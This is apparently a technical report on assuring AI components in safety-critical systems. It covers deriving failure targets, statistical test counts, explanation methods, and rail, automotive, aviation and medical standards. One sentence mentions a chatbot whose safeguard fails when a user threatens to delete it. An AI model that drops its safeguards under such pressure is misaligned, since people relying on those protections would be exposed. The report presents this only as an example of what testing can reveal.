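# Combining black-box testing and explanation to assure AI components in safety-critical systems

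## AI components in safety-critical systems and the two kinds of evidence about them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people or do serious damage. Examples include trains, cars, aircraft and hospital equipment. More and more of these systems contain an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. This component is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples with known answers.

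Before such a system goes into service, somebody has to show that it is safe enough. For the AI component, engineers can run it on many inputs and count how often the output is unsafe. They can also try to find out what the outputs depend on. For example, a detector might report a person because of the person's outline, or because of the high-visibility vest that everyone in the training pictures wore. People want to combine the two methods because neither alone gives both the failure rate and the cause of the failures.

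### Four components and the systems around them

A Siemens-led consortium is developing remote control for trains in depots, together with AI-supported obstacle detection. A driverless train from a related project runs between depot and station at up to 40 km/h and brakes automatically for hazards on the track, according to Boursorama's *En crise, le rail allemand veut se rajeunir à l'aide de l'IA* (2026).

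Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a road-sign detector in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The detector draws boxes around the objects in a camera image and labels each box. Other software tracks the objects and determines when to steer or brake.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a stated block of airspace. In medicine, an ambulance service can use a model that monitors emergency calls and alerts the call handler to a possible cardiac arrest.

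The same error rate would cause very different amounts of harm in these four systems. Conventional navigation software can check the drone's position and override the AI component at the boundary, so the network may err fairly often without hurting anyone. The call handler can still recognise a cardiac arrest when the model misses it, but a driverless train has nobody to catch the detector's errors.

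Harm can also arise from the interaction between components. Bloomfield and Rushby recount the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in March 2018. The car's sensors detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle to unknown, and the tracking software never determined where she was heading. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether its sensors had detected something.

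### Claims, arguments and evidence

Assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) gives the definition from the standards body ISO, "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim in this sense must be true or false, and it must put limits on an unambiguously defined property. "The detector is reliable" is too vague to qualify. An acceptable claim would be "In daylight, on this line, at up to 40 km/h, the system fails to report an obstacle less than once in ten million hours". The daylight, the line and the speed limit describe the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system may operate.

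A safety argument leads from evidence to such a claim in steps that a reviewer can check. For the train, an engineer might split the claim into smaller ones, such as that the detector misses at most a given number of obstacles in a thousand, that the train meets at most a given number a day, and that the brakes act in time once the detector reports one. The evidence is the observations, measurements and experiments that support these claims, such as test records, track statistics and brake trials. The argument and evidence together form the safety case, which holds only within its stated assumptions, as Paterson and colleagues point out. If the operator moves the train to a line with heavy snow, somebody has to make the argument again.

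### Why the methods for ordinary software do not carry over

For decades, engineers have based safety cases for flight-control software mainly on understanding the software rather than on testing it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three checks on a conventional program. The specification must correctly and completely state what the system is required to do, the code must match the specification, and any code that serves no requirement, such as the unused part of a software library, must have no unacceptable effect.

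A neural network fails each of the three checks for a different reason. Nobody has a full specification of "obstacle on the track", because one high-definition video frame holds over six million values and no one can write down which combinations of them show a fallen tree. Developers supply labelled examples instead, and they often use machine learning because a specification is hard to write.

The individual weights of a neural network cannot be traced to requirements as lines of code can, so no one can pick out the weights that serve no requirement and show that they are harmless. Testers also cannot use the weights to group inputs. In a conventional program, they can read the code to see which inputs follow the same path and treat those inputs as an equivalence class, a set that the program presumably handles alike, so that testing a few stands for testing all.

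Some errors also remain however long training continues, because training reduces the average error on a finite set of examples, and the component will receive inputs outside that set. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) add in *What's Really Different with AI?* that the strong nonlinearity that lets these models fit almost any pattern also means a slight change in input can change the output greatly.

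A specification gap exists when the stated requirement does not capture what would be safe, and a performance gap exists when the requirement is right but the component does not meet it. Suppose the road-sign detector is required only to label every sign correctly. A car on a motorway might then correctly label a stop sign that applies to the exit lane and brake hard in fast traffic. This is a specification gap because the requirement left out which lane the sign applies to. It would be a performance gap if the detector labelled a stop sign as a give-way sign.

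Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation, so a hand-written driving program would face it too. The difficulties they consider specific to AI are the opacity of the model and its dependence on data sets, including their labels and coverage. I don't take this to mean that the specification gap is any easier to handle for AI components, because using data in place of a specification can hide the gap.

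Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023) describes a specification paradox. If developers train a component because they cannot specify its behaviour, they also lack a specification to test it against. Test data from the same source as the training data will have the same omissions.

### Random hardware faults and systematic errors

Hardware fails at random. A memory cell may flip, a cable may break, or a camera may stop working. Manufacturers can estimate from experience how often such failures happen, and a second, separate unit helps because the two rarely fail at the same time.

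The errors of a trained model are systematic and present from the day training ends. The same image normally produces the same wrong output on every train that runs the software, so a second copy of the network would miss the same obstacle. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, point out that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a remedy for random hardware faults. For the obstacle detector, they use another standard, ANSI/UL 4600, which lets engineers include the remaining machine-learning errors in the failure model.

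An error that is fixed in advance can still have a probability, because the inputs are unpredictable. Nobody knows when the train will next meet a scene that the network gets wrong, so failures arrive irregularly even though each is repeatable.

### Failure probability, confidence and hazard rate

The failure probability is the chance that the component gives an unsafe output on one input drawn from the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real operation. It therefore depends on the profile as well as the network. For example, suppose a hypothetical detector misses 1% of obstacles in dry weather and 20% in heavy rain. On a line where 10% of encounters happen in heavy rain, it misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% of obstacles. On a line where 40% do, it misses 8.6%.

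A single overall figure hides how reliability varies between situations. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object to the common practice of assuming that an AI component has the same failure probability in every trial. Their method divides the ODD into situations, such as rain with high wind at night, estimates reliability in each, and weights the results by how often each situation occurs. The division also shows which situations have hardly any data. The method still assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within a situation, although conditions can differ a good deal between two rainy nights.

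Test results support an estimate only if the samples are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not help to predict the next. Frames from the same video may not be independent. At 25 frames a second, 1,000 frames cover only 40 seconds and may all show the same scene, so a detector that handles the first frame will probably handle the rest.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 independent samples and the detector passes them all. The failure probability may not be zero, but the tester can state with 95% confidence that it is below 0.3%, because a detector with a failure probability of 0.3% or more would pass all 1,000 samples at most 5% of the time. The confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not the probability that this detector is safe. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian methods, such as those of Herd and colleagues, which start from an assumption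 about how likely each failure probability was before the test.

Safety targets are usually set per hour rather than per input. The tolerable hazard rate is the highest accepted frequency of a dangerous event. It is 10⁻⁷ per hour for missed obstacles in the freight-train study and, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, about 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures of commercial aircraft. An engineer converts a failure probability per input into an hourly rate by multiplying it by the number of occasions per hour on which a failure would be dangerous.

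Gleirscher and colleagues assume that twice a day either an obstacle is present or the camera data are degraded. In their model, one detection module misses such an event with probability 0.0016. That gives 2/24 × 0.0016, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour, which is one every 7,500 hours and more than a thousand times the tolerable rate. (The paper miscalculates this product as 6 × 10⁻⁵.) A line with twice as many obstacles would have twice the hazard rate with the same detector.

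### Black-box, white-box and explanation

Black-box testing means running the component on chosen inputs and judging only its outputs. White-box analysis uses the model's internals: the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the network computes for a given input) or the gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change in an input or a weight). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also has a grey-box category for partial access. An explanation is a human-readable account, produced by a stated method, of what a model's output depends on.

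"Black-box" and "white-box" describe the access that a method needs, whereas testing and explaining are purposes. People often wrongly assume that testing is always black-box and explanation always white-box.

| Access | To find or count failures | To explain outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only (black-box) | Running the component on a sample from the operational profile | LIME; sampling versions of SHAP |
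| Internals as well (white-box) | Neuron coverage | Gradient-based heat maps |

LIME makes many altered copies of an input, such as an image with different patches greyed out, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a surrogate model, which is a simple and readable imitation of the complex one, to show which patches mattered. Sampling versions of SHAP hide different combinations of input features and average how far each feature shifts the output. Neither method needs access to the model's weights. By contrast, testers need access to a network's activations to compute neuron coverage, the share of its internal units that a set of tests has activated.

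The term "black box" can also be confusing because engineers use it for neural networks themselves, meaning that no one can follow their workings. The developer of such a network still has access to all its weights, but a railway that buys the finished detector may not have any of them. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives one reason to build explanations from outside the component, which is that third parties often supply the components whose failures an engineer has to analyse.

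### What each kind of evidence can establish

Black-box tests show what the component does, regardless of how it works inside. Their results are faithful to the system's behaviour for the inputs and software version tested, but any conclusion beyond those depends on how well the test sample matches the operational profile. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is therefore too generous for safety work when it calls the results guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. The results also depend on the test oracle, which determines whether an output counts as right. If the people who labelled the images overlooked a dark object on the ballast, the detector can miss it too and still pass.

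Black-box testing can reveal a failure without identifying its cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a chatbot whose safeguard fails when a user threatens to delete the chatbot. The test doesn't show why the safeguard failed or how to repair it. A detector that misses people in wheelchairs may have had too few of them in its training data, or it may lose the outline when the software shrinks the image. More training pictures would help in the first case but do little in the second.

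An explanation can narrow this down. It can also expose a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the data but is not the reason for it, and so fails when conditions change. The high-visibility vest is an example. If everyone in the test pictures also wears a vest, a detector that relies on the vest will have a low failure rate in testing but miss someone who walks onto the track in a dark coat. A heat map that highlights only the vest would give the tester a reason to photograph people in dark coats.

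Such heat maps cannot establish a failure probability, however many are collected, because a detector may respond to the right features and still miss one person in fifty at dusk. Explanations made from outside the network show which parts of the input matter but not how the network uses them. Any explanation may also lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which it matches what drives the output. For example, a method can highlight the person's outline while the network responds to the vest.

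## Stating the safety claim and finding out what standards require

### From a hazard to a target for one component

A neural network's output can cause harm only when something acts on it, so engineers start with the whole vehicle. They list its hazards (behaviours that can lead to harm) and set a limit on how often each may happen. They need these limits to work out how often the AI component may fail.

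*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h, while the driver looks elsewhere. The paper explains the method with simplified numbers, not BMW's real ones.

In their example, a broken-down vehicle has stopped between two lanes. The car in front steers around it, and the automated car has to brake. Fleet data show one such encounter per 50 hours of driving, or 2 × 10⁻² per hour. A car that fails to react always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore cause 2 × 10⁻² × 1 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻³ fatal collisions per hour.

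The engineers next decide how much risk is acceptable. BMW's framework requires the automated car to cause less harm than human drivers, with a safety margin. Human drivers in the example cause 10 deaths in 10⁹ hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. That total has to cover every hazard, so the engineers allow 10⁻⁹ per hour for this one. Dividing this allowance by the rate for a car that never reacts gives 10⁻⁹ / (2 × 10⁻³) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the whole car may fail in at most one of every two million encounters.

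Engineers leave the causes of the failure out of this calculation. Rain makes the car more likely to miss the stopped vehicle, but in this analysis it does not change what happens once the car has failed to brake. Engineers account for rain later, when they estimate how often the sensors fail.

Some hazards need no target. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls into the gap ahead of the car about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the car did not react, this would cause severe injury only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, a rate they accept. In another example, automatic lane changes would need a lower failure rate than the planned sensors could achieve, so the engineers drop the feature.

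When a dangerous situation is continuous, engineers multiply the share of driving time spent in it by a failure rate per hour. For example, a car that follows a lorry for an hour could brake wrongly at any moment, so there are no separate encounters to count. Using the wrong unit can make a claim look far stricter or looser than it is.

### Dividing the target among the safeguards

A target of one failure in two million encounters is too demanding for a single detector. Werling and colleagues estimate that supporting that rate would take about two million encounters without a miss, which no test programme could collect for such a rare scene. Their design uses a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each sensor has its own neural network, and the car brakes when at least two of the three networks detect the obstacle.

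Suppose each channel misses 1 encounter in 4,000, a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two of the three channels miss the same encounter is about 3 × (2.5 × 10⁻⁴)², or 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. This leaves 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ of the car's allowance for the brakes, the software that locates the lane and the voting logic. About 12,000 independent encounters without a miss would support the target of 1 in 4,000 at 95% confidence, which is a feasible amount of testing.

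This argument depends on the camera and lidar failing independently. Suppose the lidar also fails in 1% of the encounters that the camera misses, perhaps because spray from a lorry blinds both. The two then fail together in 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters, which is five times the allowance for the whole car. A test of 1,000 encounters would almost certainly contain no such double miss, so finding none would provide very little evidence about how often they occur.

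Using sensors that work on different physical principles makes shared failures less likely. So does training the three networks on separate data sets, as Werling and colleagues propose. Neither measure proves independence, so the safety argument has to include independence as an explicit assumption and support it separately.

### Writing the claim

The engineers can now write a claim for the camera channel:

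> In fewer than 1 in 4,000 encounters with a vehicle partly blocking the lane, the camera channel fails to detect it in time for the car to stop. This claim applies in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, by day or night and in tunnels, but not in rain or roadworks. Test results must support it at 95% confidence.

The first part is the ODD and the figure is the target. The claim also needs its assumptions, because the figure came from them:

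- The car meets such a vehicle no more than once in 50 hours, and no more than one collision in ten is fatal.
- The camera, radar and lidar channels miss encounters independently.
- The car recognises rain and roadworks, and then hands over to the driver or stops safely.
- The brakes, lane software and voting logic together fail in no more than 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters.
- The car runs the same software version that the testers ran.

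Evidence can refute a claim written this way. A channel that met the target would miss, on average, at most three of 12,000 encounters. Ten misses would be strong evidence against the claim, because a channel exactly at the target would produce ten or more only about once in a thousand such tests.

An assumption can also fail while the network stays the same. If new fleet data showed one encounter every 25 hours, the allowance for the whole car would halve to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the camera's existing test results might no longer be good enough.

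When several claims support one conclusion, the confidence that all of them hold can be lower than the confidence in each one. If the engineers test each of the three channels at 95% confidence, the confidence that all three bounds hold may be as low as 85%. They would need about 98.3% for each channel to guarantee 95% for the set.

The words "too late for the car to stop" make the claim easy to test but somewhat pessimistic, because a detection that comes slightly late counts as a complete miss even though the car would still slow down before hitting the vehicle. For this reason Werling and colleagues record the distance at which each channel detects the obstacle and calculate the collision speed from it.

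### Matching sub-claims to evidence

A reviewer cannot check the whole claim with one kind of evidence, so the table divides it into parts. The brake-light shortcut is a hypothetical example. Nearly every stopped vehicle in a traffic jam shows brake lights, so a network could come to rely on them and then miss a broken-down car with no lights.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that fits | Result that would refute it |
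|---|---|---|
| The camera channel misses fewer than 1 in 4,000 blocking vehicles within the ODD | Black-box tests on a sample from the operational profile | More misses than the target allows |
| The channel does not rely on brake lights | An explanation, followed by tests on matched scenes with the lights on and off | Clearly more misses with the lights off |
| The car stays safe outside the tested conditions | Neither testing nor explanation alone; also a monitor, a safe fallback and tests of both | The car keeps driving itself in rain |
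| The software in the car behaves like the trained model | Ordinary verification on the target hardware | Different outputs, or outputs that arrive too late |
| The three channels fail independently | Tests of all three on the same encounters, with an analysis of shared causes | More double misses than independence predicts |

As with the high-visibility vest, a heat map that highlights the brake lights is only a reason to test. The tester measures how much the lights matter by comparing the matched scenes. They also have to change the lights without changing anything else, because a badly edited image could itself cause the misses. A clean result rules out only this shortcut.

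Behaviour outside the tested conditions is harder to assure, because testers can't sample conditions they haven't thought of. An explanation doesn't cover those conditions either, because it describes how the network handled the inputs it received. Engineers therefore often put a simpler safeguard around the component.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in the worst case, cause the battery to heat itself uncontrollably. A conventional monitor reads the voltage and temperature and blocks estimates that could lead to this. Most of the safety requirements then apply to the monitor, which engineers can verify by established methods. Some still apply to the network if the monitor cannot catch every dangerous failure.

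The fourth sub-claim is easy to overlook. Developers train a network on powerful computers, then often compress it to run on a small processor in the vehicle, which can change its outputs. Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and measure the differences in their outputs and the response times. The usual check that tests have exercised all the code is of little use here. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve full coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

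AMLAS, a published method from the University of York, organises this work in six stages. Engineers first define the component's role in the system and the safety requirements assigned to it. In the second stage, they turn these into requirements for the model, including performance and robustness to changes in the input. The next three stages cover data, training and verification of the trained model, and the last covers its integration into the system. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument, and engineers return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem. For the camera channel, the 1 in 4,000 target would enter at the first stage and the test results at the fifth.

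### Road vehicles

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) each cover a different part of car safety. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm from a system that has no fault but whose specification or performance is inadequate. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI. According to Skoglund and colleagues, engineers apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its trained models, and ISO 26262 to the rest of the vehicle function, including conventional software that prepares the model's input.

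The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, although a second edition had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026, according to ISO. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, appeared in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

These documents don't fully explain how to do the derivation shown above. Werling and colleagues object that ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle-level risk target down to the components but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done. Werling and colleagues also find that ISO 26262 fits perception poorly, because it calls for developers to correct every error they find, and no detector will ever be error-free.

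ISO 26262 does not provide the missing failure probability either. Engineers rate how often a situation occurs, how well people can control it and how severe the harm would be, then look up an integrity level in a table. The levels run from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development. The stopped vehicle is rated level B, although the calculation allows only one failure in two million encounters. The level determines how carefully engineers must work, so they still have to derive a failure probability separately.

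Explanation is optional under these documents, so an engineer could use other evidence instead. Skoglund and colleagues list it as one of seven example methods for verifying an AI system, alongside statistical tests and tests with disturbed inputs. In their list, it is meant to help engineers understand the model and find weaknesses.

### Aviation

The European regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), goes furthest in asking for explanations. EASA (2026) lists transparency and explainability among the themes of its AI framework and wants users, organisations and authorities to receive the information they need. Its guidance distinguishes development explainability, which helps engineers and certifiers trace and justify the model's behaviour, from operational explainability, which helps a pilot or air traffic controller interpret an output in time to use it.

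An explanation should be as detailed as its user needs. A certifier may want to know which image regions led a detector to report an aircraft, whereas a pilot with seconds to react may only need the aircraft's position and a warning that the detection is uncertain. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance includes heat maps and readable rules extracted from a network as possible techniques. If nobody can fully understand the model, EASA expects further safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

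Under this guidance, applicants cannot substitute explanation for testing. They must measure performance on independent data that reflect real operation and state a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs. EASA will at first accept only models that finish learning before they enter service. It will also exclude software at the two highest design assurance levels, A and B, which aviation engineers assign where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

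Most of this is still guidance or a proposal. EASA published the current issue of its concept paper in March 2024 and took comments on the next until August 2026. The new issue adds AI techniques and, according to EASA, operations in which the human user may be absent. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules. An earlier study for EASA, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), examined what explanations could contribute to certification, but its conclusions are not binding.

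The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies much more on measured behaviour. Engineers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements, so the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* suggests extensive stress testing of the component and further tests of the system and the aircraft. The FAA applies its existing regulations and agrees on the evidence with each company case by case.

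In one such case, Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on how to show compliance for a small network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes. They chose this function because the pilot makes the decision and an error would do little harm. Collins described the network, its ODD and its training data, and supplied test results.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics that applicants should cover. They are the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of its data. An engineer can assess all six without an explanation of individual outputs. The roadmap also requires pilots to understand a system's modes, operation and malfunctions, but good training and documentation could give them that understanding.

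SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication date, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The first issue of the standard will cover only models trained in advance on labelled examples, and only up to design assurance level C. It excludes human factors, so engineers will have to look elsewhere for guidance on explanations for pilots. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process when it should focus on evaluating the finished component. The two regulators could therefore ask for different evidence about the same detector even after the standard appears.

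### Railways and general safety standards

European railway engineers use EN 50126 for the safety process, EN 50129 for electronic systems and EN 50716 for software. None of these standards specifically requires an explanation of an AI component's outputs. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) at the train manufacturer Alstom write that current standards do not fully address AI and that railways use it only in functions that are not safety-critical.

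Railway standards set four safety integrity levels. At the highest, level 4, a function may have between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or roughly one every 11,000 to 110,000 years. Level 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ per hour. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues contrast these rates with the 80–99% accuracy that developers typically aim for in AI models.

The contrast is a fair warning, but accuracy is the share of inputs handled correctly, so an engineer has to convert it to an hourly failure rate before comparing the two. A detector with 99% accuracy would be far too unreliable as the only protection on a busy line, but it might be acceptable for a function that faces a dangerous situation once in many years and has an independent backup.

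The same Alstom group thinks the only safe source of trustworthy explanations at present is a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. This is sensible advice for a function with a few measured inputs, but it is of little use to the designer of an obstacle detector, which has to interpret camera images that no small decision tree can handle well.

The US standard UL 4600, which the freight-train study uses, applies to many kinds of autonomous products. The developer must present a safety case and may choose the methods that support it. An explanation can serve as evidence for assessors, but UL 4600 does not require any particular explanation method.

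The sector rules sit under IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives advice on using AI in such systems, including safer system designs and monitoring during operation, but contains no binding requirements. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that a more detailed document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is under development. A separate specification, ISO/IEC (2025), covers the objectives of explainability and the ways to achieve it. A safety engineer can use it to state what an explanation is for.

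### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

The EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to verify and validate their software and manage its risks, but it does not explicitly require explainability. In 2024, the US, Canadian and British regulators jointly issued non-binding principles that recommend telling users about a device's purpose, performance and, where available, the logic behind its outputs. England's NHS has its own clinical safety standards.

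The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must test such a system against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. The system must be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it properly, and the people who oversee it must be able to do the same. The technical documentation must describe the system's general logic to the authorities.

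The Act does not prescribe a heat map or any other technique. Its wording is looser than Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest when they conclude that compliance requires explainable AI. A clinician might interpret a risk score correctly using a clear scale, known error rates and a list of patients for whom the model is unreliable. A misleading heat map would make the score harder to interpret.

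The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in road traffic management or electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. The European Commission has also drafted guidance on which systems count as high-risk and took comments until 23 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*.

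The Act's high-risk requirements apply only indirectly to cars, trains and aircraft. Under the Act, EU lawmakers must take these requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors. EASA, for example, describes its proposal of November 2025 as a response to that part of the Act. A train manufacturer therefore has to keep track of changes in both railway law and the Act.

| Rule or guidance | Is explanation required? | For whom |
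|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | No, but engineers may use it for verification | Engineers |
| EASA guidance | Yes, for safety-related applications | Engineers, assessors and users |
| FAA roadmap | No separate requirement for individual outputs | Pilots must understand the system's modes and malfunctions |
| EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716 | No specific requirement | – |
| UL 4600 | No particular method required | Assessors, if the safety case includes it |
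| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No, advice only | Engineers |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | No explicit requirement | – |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Users must be able to interpret outputs; no set method | Users, with documentation for assessors |

### SAFEXPLAIN

Most safety standards don't specify where explanations belong in development, so a European project called SAFEXPLAIN tried to build them into the process. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated its six partners. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* describes two lines of work. One adapts functional safety management and software architecture to AI, and the other uses explanation methods from the start of model development.

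In July 2025 the partners presented a small demonstrator made of replaceable parts, as insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) reports. One part runs the AI component, and others supervise it or diagnose faults. In the space version, the component identifies a satellite and estimates its position and orientation so that another spacecraft can dock with it. The platform checks for faulty sensors and for inputs that drift from what the developers expected. The component influences the manoeuvre but does not control it alone.

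The partners planned an automotive version for assisted braking and a railway version to detect anomalies in signalling or onboard equipment. They announced that complete demonstrators for all three fields were due in September 2025, with test scenarios derived from each ODD.

A demonstrator of this kind can show that monitoring and explanation tools run alongside an AI component and fit into a safety process. A manufacturer adopting the platform would still have to derive its own failure target and test against it, because a docking spacecraft and a braking car face different hazards at different rates. It would also have to show that the explanations are faithful to its own model.

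## Testing to estimate a failure probability

Once engineers have a target, such as fewer than 1 missed vehicle in 4,000 encounters, they need to know how many tests would support it. The calculation takes one line, but its result is valid only if the test inputs, the model and the test oracle meet certain conditions. A test report can look convincing even when those conditions don't hold.

### Tests without a failure

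Suppose a detector fails each test with probability p and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this probability to be small, so that a detector that falls short of the target rarely passes by luck. Let α be the largest chance of this that the tester accepts, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = α and taking logarithms gives:

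n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For a target of 1 in 1,000, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the detector has to pass 2,995 tests without a failure.

| Target | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 11,982 | 18,419 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | about 30 million hours | about 46 million hours |

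For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so 95% confidence requires about 3/p tests, where p is the target failure probability. A reviewer can use this to check a claim without a calculator. A target ten times smaller requires ten times as many tests, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

The same reasoning applies to the last row, which is in hours instead of tests. One train running day and night would take about 3,400 years to reach 30 million hours, and a hundred trains would take about 34 years.

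Some published test counts are lower because they are based on an average estimate rather than a 95% bound. Werling and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate that initially treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). Two million encounters without a failure bring it to 5 × 10⁻⁷, the target for BMW's example car, but a 95% bound at that level requires about six million.

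### When a test fails

A single failure does not refute a target of 1 in 1,000, but the tester then needs more tests to support it. The calculation has to include every result at least as good as the one observed, so with one failure the condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

| Failures seen | Tests needed for 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | none |
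| 1 | about 4,700 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 3 | about 7,800 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose they plan 2,995 tests, see one failure, then continue to 4,700, hoping to see no more. A detector that fails exactly 1 test in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

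Requiring zero failures also rejects many good detectors. A detector that fails only 1 test in 2,000, twice as good as required, passes all 2,995 tests only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for limiting both kinds of wrong decision. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of passing a detector at the limit and a 20% chance of rejecting one that is twice as good, about 20,000 tests are needed.

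The permitted number of failures must also be chosen carefully. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) check a developer's claim that a component fails 5% of the time, give or take half a percentage point. They require 9,326 tests and permit at most 513 failures. That is 5.5% of the tests, so a component that really fails 5.5% of the time would pass about half the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 5.5%, the tester could permit only about 476 failures.

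### Why driving tests run to millions of kilometres

To show with 95% confidence that its car has a serious failure less than once in 100,000 hours, a manufacturer needs about 300,000 hours of driving without one, which is 15 million kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. In BMW's example, human drivers cause 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Showing that an automated car is no worse would take 300 million hours, or 15 billion kilometres, without a death.

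Werling and colleagues call this the "Approval Trap". A company that builds the car first and then tries to prove its safety only by driving it would need a large fleet and many years. If it updated the software in the meantime, it might have to start again.

Testing the sensors separately can reduce the number of tests needed to estimate a car's failure probability. In one example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in the same 1,000 encounters, which gives average estimates of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% for their miss probabilities. If the car brakes when at least two sensors detect a pedestrian, and the sensors fail independently, it fails to brake in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

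### Inputs that match the operational profile

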